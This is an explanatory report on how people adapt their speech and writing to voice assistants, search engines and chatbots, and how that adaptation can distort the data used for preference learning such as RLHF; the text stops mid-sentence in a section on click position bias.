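# How people adapt their language and behaviour to AI systems, and what this does to preference learning

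## What does it mean to adapt to a machine, and how do models learn from people?

People adjust how they speak and write to suit whoever they are addressing, including machines. They slow down for a voice assistant and type bare keywords into a search box. Adaptation is any change in wording, requests, wants or judgements that people make because the other party is a machine. Adaptation matters to AI developers because they use records of these exchanges for preference learning, which trains a model to produce what people's choices, ratings or reactions suggest they prefer. If people behave differently with a machine than they otherwise would, a model trained on these records may learn a distorted version of what they want.

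### Four layers of adaptation

A person planning a trip to Paris with a parent who tires easily might open a chatbot and type only "paris hotels".

The traveller would probably have used a whole sentence with a travel agent. Dropping the greeting and the verb doesn't change the request, since "Could you suggest some hotels in Paris?" asks for the same thing, but leaving out the parent does. The traveller could use a hotel with a lift, close to a metro station, and perhaps some help planning short days, but has asked only for hotels. The machine-legible want is the part of a want that people express because they expect the system to understand and act on it, which here is only a city and a type of building.

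The style of a query does not reliably show how much of the request it includes. "paris hotel lift near metro elderly parent" is clipped but leaves out very little, while a polite, full sentence about hotels in Paris can omit the parent, just as a two-word query would.

What people want may also change. After years of scrolling through hotel listings, the traveller may come to think of planning a trip as picking from a list, and no longer want help with the pace of the days. One way to find out would be to have the traveller talk to a human travel agent. If the traveller mentions the parent within a minute, only the request had changed. But if the parent never comes up, even when the agent asks what would make the trip a good one, then what the traveller wants has changed too.

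The traveller may also adapt when judging the answer. The chatbot returns ten central hotels sorted by price, and the traveller clicks the thumbs-up. The list may be what they wanted. But they may be judging it against the two words they typed, or against what they expect of a computer, and might have thought the same list careless if it came from a travel agent.

An omission counts as adaptation only if the machine is the reason for it, and people often leave things out with each other too. In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, Petrasch and Jucks (2026) showed 327 university students short scenarios in which a student talks to ChatGPT's voice function. In one, the chatbot tells Hannah that the cafeteria will stay open for another half hour, but she finds the doors locked and replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." Participants expected the chatbot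 to recognise the sarcasm and reply accordingly, even though it could not know about the doors and the line was read aloud in a neutral voice. Earlier experiments had found the same bias in how people judge human listeners. So the traveller may have left out the parent because a machine seemed unlikely to use the information, or because the parent was so much on their mind that two words felt like enough. Only the first would be adaptation, and we can't tell from the typed record which it was.

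### Accommodation, register and alignment

In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Howard Giles and colleagues began developing communication accommodation theory, the main theory of how people adjust to a conversational partner. They drew on studies of accents and of bilingual speakers switching languages. According to *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Ogay, 2007), people adjust to their partners to manage their social distance from them. In convergence, speakers make their language more like their partner's. For instance, a travel agent in Wales shifted her pronunciation towards that of each client, up or down the social scale.

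Divergence is the opposite, where speakers make their speech less like the other person's. In *Communication, context, and consequence*, Giles, Coupland and Coupland describe an experiment that provoked it. Adults learning Welsh in a language laboratory answered survey questions from a very English-sounding speaker, who at one point called Welsh a "dying language with a dismal future". The learners broadened their Welsh accents in their replies, and some used Welsh words. One woman said nothing for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude verb into the microphone.

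People can also keep their own style, which the theory calls maintenance. When a researcher asked pedestrians in Montreal for directions, 30% of the English speakers addressed in French answered in English, including people who spoke French well enough to reply in it. Only 3% of the French speakers addressed in English answered in French. Giles and Ogay attribute the gap to the higher status of English speakers in the city at the time.

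People can adjust too much, which the theory calls over-accommodation. Younger people talking to older ones, for example, often choose very simple topics and speak slowly whatever the listener's abilities. Some nurses in homes for the elderly even used baby talk, which residents who could look after themselves found demeaning, though some of the frailer residents liked it. A person who gives a capable chatbot three-word commands may be making a similar mistake, but the chatbot won't take offence, so they have no reason to stop.

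People accommodate to others for both social and practical reasons. They tend to like those who resemble them, so convergence can win approval. A shared style also makes it easier to be understood, and in tourist areas of Thailand, local people in the service trades learned visitors' languages because their income depended on it. The practical motive seems to explain "paris hotels" better, since it is hard to see whose approval the traveller would want. But theorists have not settled why people accommodate to machines. In *Communication Accommodation Theory*, Giles and Gardikiotis (2025) consider liking, a sense of shared identity and even fear as possible motives, and conclude that the answer depends on the setting and on what people already believe about the machine.

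In conversations between people, too, Giles and two colleagues found that speakers shift towards how they believe their partner speaks, even if the partner actually speaks differently. In their experiments, pairs of unequal status started out sounding alike and ended up further apart. The lower-status speaker sped up and adopted a more standard accent, to match how high-status people supposedly talk, and the higher-status speaker did the reverse. People who type keywords to a chatbot that writes in full paragraphs may be doing something similar, adapting to an old idea of what computers can read rather than to how the chatbot writes.

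If someone types that way into every text box, "register" is a better word than "accommodation". Cohn, Barreda and colleagues (2024), in *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, define a register as a systematic set of speech adjustments for a whole category of listener or situation, such as the high, swooping pitch that adults use with infants. A speaker already has a register before the conversation starts, whereas accommodation can change from turn to turn in response to one partner.

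Alignment is a third process, and it may not require a motive or a belief about the partner. Garrod and Pickering (2004), in *Why is conversation so easy?*, argue that people in dialogue come to share words and structures largely automatically, much as perceiving an action can prompt a person to imitate it. If the traveller starts writing "arrondissement" after the chatbot does, automatic alignment may be the whole explanation. A commentary, *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004), objects that automatic processes cannot explain much of real dialogue, and allows for other processes that are less automatic but not fully deliberate.

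### Two accounts of talk to machines

Researchers disagree about what people bring to a conversation with a machine. In the 1990s the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that computers are social actors (CASA). As Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) summarise the idea in *Building a Stronger CASA*, people carry social scripts in memory, which are mental templates for familiar encounters such as ordering a beer. A machine that shows enough social cues, for instance by using language, triggers those scripts, and people follow them without stopping to consider that they are dealing with a computer. Participants in Nass's experiments rated a computer more favourably when the researchers had labelled it their teammate. They also gave a computer a better evaluation when it asked for one itself than when they filled in a separate paper form, as if they were being polite to it.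 This result bears directly on preference learning, because people who click a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer are also judging the machine from inside the conversation.

The finding may no longer hold. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study and found that participants no longer treated the computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that the effect lasts only while a technology is new. The theory does not seem to apply to robots either, since people in the experiments in *One size fits all?* did not show robots the same consideration they showed other people. Petrasch and Jucks accept Heyselaar's result but still expect people to apply social rules to chatbots, because chatbots are still new and give far stronger social cues than desktop computers did. Their sarcasm experiment fits that expectation, though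 it included no human listener for comparison.

Gambino and colleagues offer a rival account. After decades of living with computers, they argue, people have developed separate scripts for machines and now follow those just as unthinkingly. If so, people should speak consistently differently to a device than to a person, even when both say the same things and make the same errors. If human social rules carry over instead, people should talk to both in the same way. Cohn and colleagues ran that comparison with Amazon's Alexa, and both adults and children spoke differently to the device, which favours learned routines. Cohn and Zellou's earlier experiment, *Prosodic Differences in Human- and Alexa-Directed Speech, but Similar Local Intelligibility Adjustments*, gave more mixed results. People again used a distinct overall style for Alexa, but when the listener misheard a word, they repaired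 the error in much the same way as they did for a human.

So people may well both carry over politeness from human conversation and follow routines they learned for computers. Zellou and Holliday, in *Linguistic analysis of human-computer interaction*, point out that someone can behave socially towards a computer without regarding it as a person's equal. The two behaviours would cause different errors in preference learning. Politeness would make ratings too kind, while learned routines would leave old habits in the requests, such as keywords that people picked up from earlier systems and kept using when they no longer needed to.

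### How a model learns from preferences

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) outline in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. It starts with prompts, the texts that people type to a model. Developers can take these from real conversations or pay people to write them. For each prompt, the model generates two or more answers, and a person picks the best or rates each one. Early work on language models had people choose among four answers, and later work moved to pairs. The developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to give a number for how good an answer to a prompt is. Then they train the chatbot further so that its answers score higher. They use the reward model at this stage because people could not rate every answer the training produces. Some developers skip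 the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but they still depend on the same kind of data.

A formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry connects scores to choices. Write x for the prompt, A and B for two answers, and r(x,A) for the score of answer A. Then:

P(A preferred to B given x) = exp r(x,A) / (exp r(x,A) + exp r(x,B))

Suppose x is "paris hotels", A is the list of ten central hotels, and B is a reply that first asks who is travelling. The reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. Since exp 2 is about 7.39 and exp 1 is about 2.72, the probability that a judge prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or roughly 73%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about an 88% chance.

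Training runs this calculation backwards. Developers can't observe scores, so they adjust the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the choices judges made. If 73 out of 100 judges pick the list, a score gap of about 1 fits best. The formula has no term for why they picked it, or for anything about the person beyond x. The tired parent therefore becomes hidden context, a fact that affects what the traveller wants but that the data do not record, and each answer gets one score for everybody who typed those two words.

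Lambert and colleagues question the assumptions behind learning from human preferences. Reinforcement learning developed around problems in which the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. But human preferences change with experience, which could include experience with machines, and a reward model trained on last year's comparisons would not reflect the change.

### Where adaptation can enter

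Adaptation can affect the training data before anyone judges an answer. A traveller who assumes that a chatbot can't help plan a trip around a frail parent will never ask, so the data will lack that prompt and nobody will know it is missing. Adaptation also shapes the prompts that people do write. Clipped wording is probably a smaller problem than missing information, since a model can learn that "paris hotels" means the same as a polite full sentence, but it has much less evidence from which to infer the parent's needs if the request doesn't mention the parent.

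It also matters who judges the answers. A traveller who clicks the thumbs-up knows about the parent, whether or not the click reflects it. A paid annotator who compares two answers to "paris hotels" sees only the prompt and has to imagine a typical traveller. Annotators may well also reward the tidy list because they have learned to expect tidy lists from a computer. A choice that means "good, for a machine" looks the same in the data as one that means "this is what I wanted".

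Researchers outside the AI companies can study real prompts in two large public collections. WildChat contains about a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) used it to measure how far people converge with a chatbot. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 language models. The research group LMSYS collected them in 2023 from its public demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers side by side.

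## How do people change their speech for voice assistants?

Some of the most carefully controlled studies of how people adapt to AI systems are about speech. Researchers can have the same person read the same script to a device and to a human, then measure how the voice changes. Michelle Cohn and Georgia Zellou, of the phonetics laboratory at the University of California, Davis, have run several such experiments.

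### One script, two listeners

To compare Alexa with a human listener, Cohn and Zellou had 53 students in a soundproof booth read aloud short sentences such as "The word is bat." A recorded voice replied, either Alexa's or that of "Melissa", a research assistant, each for half of the session. The voice either confirmed the word or said it was unsure whether the word was "bought" or "bat", and the student then read the sentence again. Both voices made mistakes in half of the trials.

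*Acoustic-phonetic properties of Siri- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Segedin and Zellou, 2022) used a similar script but varied the number of mistakes. One group of 30 people spoke to a Siri voice and a human voice that each got 8 of 56 words wrong. For a second group of 31, each voice got 34 wrong. In the later comparison of adults and children, Cohn and colleagues replaced the recordings with a live experimenter and a real Amazon Echo, both on a video call. The 68 adults and 49 children aged 7 to 12 were all native English speakers from California.

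None of the devices processed what people said. The researchers used recordings for Siri and Alexa, and a fixed script with timed pauses for the Echo, to avoid real recognition errors. Any difference in how people spoke to the device therefore came from what they believed about it or how it sounded.

The table shows how speech to the device differs from speech to the human. Pitch differences are in semitones (one semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys). The Siri and Echo studies report how far speech to each listener is from the average of the two, so the difference between speech to the device and speech to the human is twice the published figure.

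| Device | Speakers | Words misheard | Loudness | Pace | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa voice, Cohn and Zellou | 53 students | 50% | No difference | Slower by a few hundredths of a syllable per second | Higher by a few hundredths of a semitone, slightly more varied |
| Siri voice, few errors, Cohn and colleagues | 30 adults | 14.3% | About 3 decibels louder | No difference in vowel length | Same average, range about a quarter of a semitone narrower |
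| Siri voice, many errors, Cohn and colleagues | 31 adults | 60.7% | Louder only as the session went on | No difference in vowel length | Lower and more varied as the session went on |
| Amazon Echo, Cohn and colleagues | 68 adults, 49 children | 16.7% | Not measured | Sentences about a tenth longer | Higher by about a quarter of a semitone in children, under a tenth in adults |

People changed their speech for the device in all four comparisons, but not in the same way. The Acoustical Society of America's press release *Hey Siri, Can You Hear Me?* (2023) summarized Zellou and Cohn's work as showing louder, slower speech with less pitch variation. But speech to Alexa was no louder, and its pitch varied more.

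Most of the differences are also tiny. In the Alexa experiment, students raised their pitch by about 0.8 of a semitone when either voice was there to reply, compared with reading the same sentences alone. Their pitch was only a few hundredths of a semitone higher with Alexa than with Melissa. A bystander might notice only the 3 extra decibels for Siri and the longer sentences for the Echo.

It is unclear why pitch went in opposite directions. Half of the replies in the Alexa experiment included an interjection such as "Darn!" or "Awesome!", which may have led people to speak in a livelier way, while Siri stayed neutral. For Siri, Cohn and colleagues suggest that people speak with less emotion to a machine, or that they flattened their voices to match the monotone they expected. The Siri recordings were no flatter than the human ones, so if the second explanation is right, people were converging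 on a stereotype of machine speech, much as the speakers of unequal status converged on stereotypes in Giles's experiments.

Students expected Siri to understand them less well than a human would. When 23 other students listened to the recordings and rated how well each speaker would understand them, they scored Siri about 40 points lower than the human on a 100-point scale, even though they had heard only the voices and Siri had made no mistakes.

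### Before and after a mistake

When a listener misheard a sentence, people changed it as they repeated it. These changes depended much less on the listener than their overall speaking style did.

After a mistake in the Alexa experiment, students repeated the sentence slightly louder, slower and at a higher pitch, and did so equally for Alexa and Melissa. When the voice confused two vowels, they also pronounced vowels made at the back of the mouth even further back, away from the vowel in the wrong word. In the Siri experiment, people lengthened a misheard vowel by the same amount for both listeners, but their repairs were quieter than their first attempts. The only repair specific to Siri came after a mistake about a final consonant, such as "bed" for "Ben", when people exaggerated the vowel more for Siri than for the human, but only in the group that encountered few errors.

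People do not consistently speak louder when they correct a computer's error. Among the older studies of computer errors that Cohn and colleagues tabulate, six measured loudness. Three found that people spoke louder, two found that they spoke more quietly, and one found no change. Slower or longer speech was a more consistent finding. In one of the older experiments, people kept exaggerating their speech for a while after the correction, then gradually returned to normal. Some early speech recognisers did worse on exaggerated speech, so exaggerating after an error could cause another one.

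Both adults and children stretched out their sentences and raised their pitch after the listener made a mistake, whether the listener was an Echo or a person. Pitch rose more with the Echo, mainly because of the children. When the listener got the word right, people shortened the repetition, but less so for the Echo. They seem to have kept making some extra effort with the device even when it wasn't needed.

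### Learned routine or ordinary courtesy?

The shared repairs look like habits carried over from human conversation, while Cohn and Zellou take the register as a sign of learned routines. But the register is weaker evidence for separate scripts than it appears, because people also change their voices for non-native speakers and for listeners who are hard of hearing. Someone who speaks up for Siri may be following the human habit of speaking clearly to anyone likely to mishear, rather than a special script for machines. The large difference in how well students expected Siri and the human to understand them fits this explanation.

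In *Vocal Effort in Human Interactions with Voice-AI*, Bradshaw, Perepelytsia and Dellwo tried to separate the effect of talking to a machine from the effect of needing to be understood. They had 39 Swiss German speakers read the same sentences to two mock systems, one that supposedly had to work out the words and one that only had to recognise who was speaking. Average pitch was higher with both systems than when participants read aloud to nobody, but the rise was about three times as large for the system that had to understand the words. Much of the extra effort therefore seems to come from wanting to be understood. The experiment has a flaw, though, because the first system had a female voice and the second a male one, and the speakers' pitch moved towards that of each voice. The speakers also knew speech recognisers from daily life but had no experience of systems that recognise who is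 speaking.

Past failures could teach people to expect more failures, and the children in the Echo experiment fit that account. They raised their pitch for Alexa more than adults did, although one might have expected children to treat it more like a person. Voice assistants understand children badly. In one earlier study that Cohn and colleagues cite, an assistant correctly answered only half of the queries from children aged 5 to 10. In another, the best recogniser accurately transcribed 18% of the speech of children around age 5.

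Cohn and Mengesha (2024), in *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments*, asked people to imagine talking to a voice assistant, to a close friend or relative, and to a stranger. Participants spoke more slowly and with a flatter pitch to the assistant, regardless of how often they reported recognition errors in their own lives. The test is rough because it relies on imagined conversations and remembered error rates, but the result suggests that people may have a general idea of how to talk to a machine, rather than simply learning from their own bad experiences.

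People who saw the device as somewhat like a person also used this register. About half of the adults and children in the Echo experiment said Alexa seemed at least somewhat like a real person. Overall, this half lengthened their sentences and raised their pitch for Alexa as much as the others did.

All of these assistants predate household devices that run on large language models. The register won't necessarily disappear as soon as recognition improves, since people used it even with recordings that had no speech recognition. They would first have to notice the improvement and come to trust it.

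### Alexa as the third person in the room

*Comparing Phonetic Changes in Computer-Directed and Human-Directed Speech*, by Raveh, Steiner and colleagues, analysed recordings of 27 German students doing two tasks with a working Alexa and a male partner. The students made appointments using a calendar that only Alexa could open, and tried to answer trivia questions with its help. This was closer to how people use voice assistants at home than reading word lists alone. Each student spoke to both Alexa and the partner in the same conversation, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of speech directly.

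Students' loudness differed between Alexa and their human partner in 89% of the 54 conversations. They tended to be louder with Alexa, although the device and the partner were about equally far away. Pitch differed in 74% and was usually higher for Alexa. Students may simply have been matching the pitch of the voice they heard, since Alexa had a female voice and the partner was a man. Speaking rate differed in only 13%. These percentages show how often the researchers could detect a difference, but not how large it was.

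Students in the three-way conversations slowed down mainly when Alexa had failed to understand them. This differs from the laboratory studies, where slower or longer speech was among the more consistent changes. The students may have avoided speaking slowly unless they needed to because they had a task to finish, while someone reading a list of words aloud in a booth has little reason to hurry.

The partner also affected how people spoke to the device. In *Three's a Crowd?*, Raveh, Siegert and colleagues compared these conversations with others in which the same students used Alexa alone. The students' loudness and pitch differed between the two settings in two thirds of the comparisons. They converged on Alexa's voice somewhat more often when alone, with 58% of the cases of convergence occurring in that setting. But convergence was uncommon in both settings, and in about two thirds of all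 the conversations the researchers found none in loudness, pitch or rate. Students may have converged less with a partner present because people find it more natural to adjust to another human, or because two voices left them with no single one to match.

Changes in loudness and pitch are the best measured form of adaptation, but they probably do little harm to preference learning. If a system turns speech into text and developers train on the text, loudness and pitch are lost before training. Changes in word choice remain in the transcript, and requests that people decide not to make are missing from it.

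### What people do when the assistant fails

When a voice assistant fails, the simplest response is to repeat the request, and age seems to affect how people do this. In one study that Cohn and colleagues describe, most preschoolers playing a game with Alexa raised their voices after an error, and about a third tried another phrasing or pronunciation. At a Swedish museum exhibit with a talking computer character, children aged 9 to 12 mostly got louder and exaggerated their speech, while adults tended to rephrase. A louder repeat would appear in a log as the same sentence twice. When an adult rephrases, the new wording may express what they want better, or it may just be a simpler version that the machine is more likely to accept.

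Other people stop using the assistant for the task. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, had 30 African American users keep a two-week video diary about their experiences with voice technology. Participants had the most trouble dictating and sending messages, and some also struggled with playing music or with particular names. One said Siri had called the wrong person, which led to an awkward conversation. Another found that dictation had reversed the meaning of a message.

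After failures like these, some participants did the task by hand, for example by opening the timer app themselves instead of asking Siri. A woman who had to reread and correct a dictated text remarked, "I might as well have typed it out myself." Of the 22 participants who explained why they were dissatisfied, 7 mentioned having to do the task manually. The people who opened the timer app still wanted a timer. But if they skip the assistant next time, its log will contain one failed request and no later ones, and they will seem to have lost interest in timers.

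The diary shows how the range of requests people make could shrink, but not by how much. It lasted only two weeks, and many of its questions were about bad experiences, so it does not show how often people give up on a kind of request for good, or whether they end up with a handful of commands they trust.

Distrust can narrow requests too, even if the assistant hears every word. *An Empirical Study of Older Adult's Voice Assistant Use* examined how 201 older adults look for health information and found that they used voice assistants to check information rather than to find it, and showed signs of distrust. The researchers also interviewed 35 older adults who tried asking an assistant about flu, migraine and high blood pressure. When these exchanges broke down, it was often because people expected too much of the device and approached it as they would a human conversation partner. So someone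 may keep important questions for other sources and still talk to the assistant as if it could follow an ordinary conversation.

### Who has to adapt most

People whose speech a recogniser handles poorly may have to change how they talk for the device to work at all, while others can mostly talk as they like. In 2020, Stanford researchers tested the leading speech recognition systems in the United States. The systems made twice as many errors on words spoken by African Americans as on the same words spoken by white people, according to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*. Newer recognisers may have narrowed the gap, so the figure should not be applied to today's assistants, but people formed their habits with the systems available at the time.

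In the study by Mengesha and colleagues, 28 of the 30 diary keepers (93%) said they changed how they spoke to get better results. The researchers chose people who already blamed errors on the way they talk, so this share is not an estimate for African Americans in general. The diaries are more useful for showing what these people did and how they felt. One said that it worked best to "talk real clear, and don't use slang words". Another objected to having to change "how I speak and who I am, just to talk to technology".

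Twenty of the participants said that adapting bothered them, and 16 found it frustrating. Fifteen of 28 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology did not understand people of their racial group, while 9 disagreed, 8 of those 9 strongly. Five participants attributed errors to their own way of speaking or to misspeaking. These findings are self-reported, and the researchers did not measure which features of their dialect participants changed. The slower, flatter speech that Cohn and Mengesha recorded may be separate from these dialect changes, because speakers of other kinds of English also slow down or flatten their pitch for devices.

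Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, found a similar burden among 30 Black older adults in lower-income areas who used a Google Home to ask about their health. Code-switching usually means moving between languages or dialects to suit the company. For many Black Americans, it also means adopting the speech and manner that a workplace or institution treats as proper, sometimes to avoid prejudice. The participants felt they had to do this for the assistant too. Code-switching can be tiring and distracting, and a smart speaker brings it into the home, where people might otherwise have been able to stop.

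A human listener can make some effort to adapt to a speaker. But Halcyon Lawrence, a scholar of technical communication, said in Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias* that she could not negotiate with voice assistants "unless I adapt my language patterns". Some people do benefit from adapting. Harrington and colleagues cite studies in which non-native speakers used Standard English with voice assistants to practise it, or to present themselves as upwardly mobile.

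The unequal burden can also distort the data that developers use to fix it. If African American speakers avoid their own dialect when they talk to a device, recordings of ordinary use will contain less of it than their speech elsewhere, and a developer could conclude that the recogniser already handles the dialect well enough. Mengesha and colleagues recommend deliberately collecting more varied speech, and one of their participants offered to supply voice samples. These samples would have to come from people talking as they do at home or with friends, because people who treat the recording as another conversation with a machine may adapt their speech for that too.

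## What did search engines teach people to type?

People typed queries like "paris hotels" into search engines long before they talked to Alexa. The engines' logs hold millions of queries from people who weren't taking part in an experiment. Researchers can use them to study whether people have a separate way of writing for machines, and whether they drop it once it is no longer necessary. But as Jansen and colleagues noted in a study of Excite, an early search engine, a log contains no information about the people who typed the queries.

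### Nouns without a sentence

Most search queries are short. In *Searching the web*, Spink, Wolfram and colleagues studied over a million searches on Excite and found that most people used few search terms and rarely used the advanced features. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) reports that the queries in a later log of about 15 million from Microsoft's MSN search averaged 2.4 words. About 90% were shorter than five words, and only about one in a thousand had twelve or more.

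People mostly keep the names of things. Barr, Jones and Regelson (2008), in *The Linguistic Structure of English Web-Search Queries*, labelled the parts of speech in a sample of Yahoo queries. Proper nouns made up 40% of the words and other nouns 31%, while verbs made up about 2%. The queries still had some grammar. Of the 222 that the researchers classified by structure, 155 were noun phrases such as "free mp3s", 19 were what they called word salad, such as "mp3s free", and one was a question.

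People also drop capital letters. Only 17% of the queries in a larger Yahoo sample contained any. A program trained on newspaper text to label parts of speech correctly labelled 48% of the words in queries, but 89% once Barr and colleagues had capitalised the proper nouns. So a change in writing style alone can make a program that learned from ordinary prose less accurate. When they trained the program on about 2,450 labelled queries instead, it reached 79% without help from capitals, which suggests that a model can learn much of this style from enough examples.

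In *Search in the Lost Sense of “Query”*, Pang and Kumar (2011) compared search queries with questions that members of the public asked each other on Yahoo Answers. They counted function words, such as "the", "of" and "my", which hold a sentence together but carry little meaning of their own. These made up 13% of the words in keyword queries, 39% in queries phrased as questions, and 44% in questions on Yahoo Answers.

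Pronouns differed more, making up 9.1% of the words on Yahoo Answers, 3.4% in question queries and 0.7% in keyword queries. Pang and Kumar attribute the gap between Yahoo Answers questions and question queries to simpler sentences in search. But people also use pronouns to describe their own circumstances, as in "my mother gets tired easily", so the gap may partly reflect searchers giving less context. The comparison can't show whether it does, because the people and topics on the two sites were different.

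### Did people learn the style?

Pang and Kumar expected people who searched a lot to gradually stop asking questions, because short queries fetch more results and engines rank pages mainly by the content words. To test this, they followed a year of Yahoo queries from December 2009. They treated queries that led to a click on the same page as attempts to find the same thing, and kept only pages that people went on clicking all year. For these pages, the share of clicks that came from questions averaged about 4% and rose by about 0.07 of a percentage point a month.

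Heavy users hadn't given up questions either. People who made around 300 searches a month phrased a larger share of them as questions than light users did, and the share fell again only among the very heaviest users. But someone who searches twice a week may have been doing it for ten years, so search frequency is a poor way to separate novices from experts. Following beginners, especially children, from their first query would be a better test.

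Older logs don't show people gradually picking up the style either. Jansen and Spink, in *How are we searching the World Wide Web?*, compared nine studies of five search engines in the United States and Europe. People came to view fewer pages of results, but Hook (2006), in *Study of Search Engine Transaction Logs Shows Little Change*, wrote that searching habits barely changed over the seven years covered. People could have learned to type keywords before then, from library catalogues or in their first weeks online, and the logs would not show it.

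What people do when they move to a new system is better evidence of learning. *Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025) found that when people used chat-based search, those used to search engines wrote rigid, structured prompts, while those used to voice assistants gave short commands. Psychologists call this functional fixedness, the tendency to see a tool only in terms of its familiar use. The two groups may also differ in other ways, but a wish to save effort alone would not obviously make them write differently.

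### A few seconds saved

Effort is still a serious alternative explanation, because keywords are quicker to type and for years worked just as well. *Questions vs. Queries in Informational Search Tasks* (White, Richardson and Yih, 2015) estimated that about 10% of queries to a major search engine had a specific question behind them, but people phrased only about 3% as questions. The researchers then gave paid online workers 103 search tasks and asked them to write keywords, a question for a search engine or a question for anyone. The table gives the median for each measure, so the times do not add up exactly.

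| | Keywords | Question for a search engine | Question for anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 25 characters | 43 characters | 44 characters |
| Pause before typing | 3.6 seconds | 5.0 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Typing time | 9.7 seconds | 15.5 seconds | 13.1 seconds |
| Total time | 14.6 seconds | 21.7 seconds | 16.5 seconds |

Other workers rated the top results from two commercial engines without seeing what anyone had typed. They rated the results of all three versions about equally, and typing keywords saved two to seven seconds.

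Effort doesn't explain the pauses as easily. Workers took two seconds longer to start typing a question for a search engine than one for anyone, even though the finished questions were nearly identical. White and colleagues suggest that the workers were trying to pick words likely to appear on web pages.

Effort and learning probably work together. People save typing when extra words wouldn't improve the results, but they have to learn when that is. The two explanations lead to different predictions when a new system can use the extra words. If people were only saving effort, they should start writing more as soon as it improves the results, whereas a habit would make them slow to change.

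### Are queries getting longer in AI search?

Google says searches are getting longer. In *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (2026), Mohan, a Google vice president, wrote that the average search in AI Mode, the company's chatbot-style search, is three times as long as a traditional one. This figure compares two products, and people may take their complicated questions to AI Mode while still typing "paris hotels" into the ordinary box. By October 2026 Mohan was telling advertisers simply that query length had tripled. Rijo (2026), in *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer*, pointed out that this claim lacked a market, a time period and a baseline.

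An independent analysis of Google's own data shows a much smaller change. *Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) analysed six months of the search data that a European Union law requires Google to share with competitors. Distinct English queries from Ireland averaged 28.4 characters in March 2026 and 29.0 in August. However, the data's privacy rules remove any English query longer than 58 characters, which is where most conversational searches would be. The EU chose that limit to cut off the longest 5% of distinct queries from 2025. By fitting a curve to the remaining queries, the paper estimates that the limit cut off about 8% in the six months studied. If the estimate is right, long queries are becoming more common, but short ones are still the great majority.

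*AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports* (Kerhoas, 2026) found no clear shift to longer queries across more than 400 Google Ads accounts, but the reports leave out so much AI search that they could easily miss one. GSC Wizard, a company that sells search-analysis software, examined the search records of 155 websites in *AI Mode Queries in Search Console* and found that replies to an AI, such as "yes please", had grown 21-fold in 16 months. But AI Mode itself was growing quickly over that time, so the increase doesn't show that anyone changed how they search.

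Comparisons between searches with and without an AI summary can also mislead because the query itself affects whether a summary appears. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google displayed summaries for 95% of queries from a collection of questions asking for simple explanations, but only 17% of shopping queries. Summaries were also more common for longer queries in general, so searches with a summary would be longer on average even if nobody had changed their habits.

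The most detailed evidence comes from scientific search. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI tools run by the Allen Institute for AI with Semantic Scholar, the institute's traditional search engine for papers. Queries averaged 5 words on Semantic Scholar, 17 on an AI tool that finds papers and 37 on one that writes reports. Some people pasted in whole paragraphs from their drafts, which raised the averages. Keywords were still the most common query style on both AI tools, even among people who had already made more than ten queries.

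On the report-writing tool, the odds that someone clicked through to a paper were 47% higher when their query described their situation at length. People who write that much may just be keener to read the results. But if the added context helped, people who stuck to keywords were giving up better answers to save some typing, which looks more like habit than a sensible choice. Keywords may still be enough for someone who only wants a list of papers on a topic.

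Other services show the same split. *A Unified Structured Query Understanding Framework for Industrial Semantic Search* (2026) reports that premium members of a job site in 2025 averaged 2.5 words per query in the classic search and 3.3 in a newer version designed to interpret meaning. The median was two words in both, and the gap appeared among the longer queries. The longest tenth of queries started at 3 words in the classic search and 5 in the new one, and the longest 1% started at 11 and 18. In a sample of 1,000 real queries to a Danish AI answer system, *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) counted 40% as keyword-style and 21% as well-formed sentences.

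So a minority of searches have become much longer while the typical one has hardly changed. This partial change suggests that the habit of typing keywords can outlast its usefulness, but doesn't stop people from writing at length when they have a reason to. If people typed keywords only while it helped, the typical search would probably have grown longer too. To separate habit from choice, researchers would need to follow the same people with the same needs across old and new systems.

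A long query may also be adapted to the machine. Someone who pastes in three paragraphs and adds formatting instructions is not writing as they would to a librarian, and may have learned a new way of writing for AI. Search logs will also become harder to interpret as chatbots do more of the searching. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that nearly 80% of users' prompts had more than 20 words, but the chatbots turned almost all of them into web queries of fewer than 10 to 15 words. Search logs may therefore contain keywords that no person typed.

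### What clicks taught search engines

Search companies also had to learn from behaviour that their own systems had shaped. People rarely rate results. Even on the Allen Institute's AI tools, users left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on fewer than 2% of answers. Developers therefore trained ranking systems on clicks, assuming that people click what they want. But people usually start at the top of the page, so a result placed there gets some of its clicks because of its position, an effect called position bias.

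In 2005, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues tested the effect in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*. They tracked people's eyes as they used Google, and secretly swapped the top two results for some participants. People still tended to click whichever result came first. They had come to trust Google's order, and that trust affected how they judged the results.

The usual correction separates seeing a result from wanting it:

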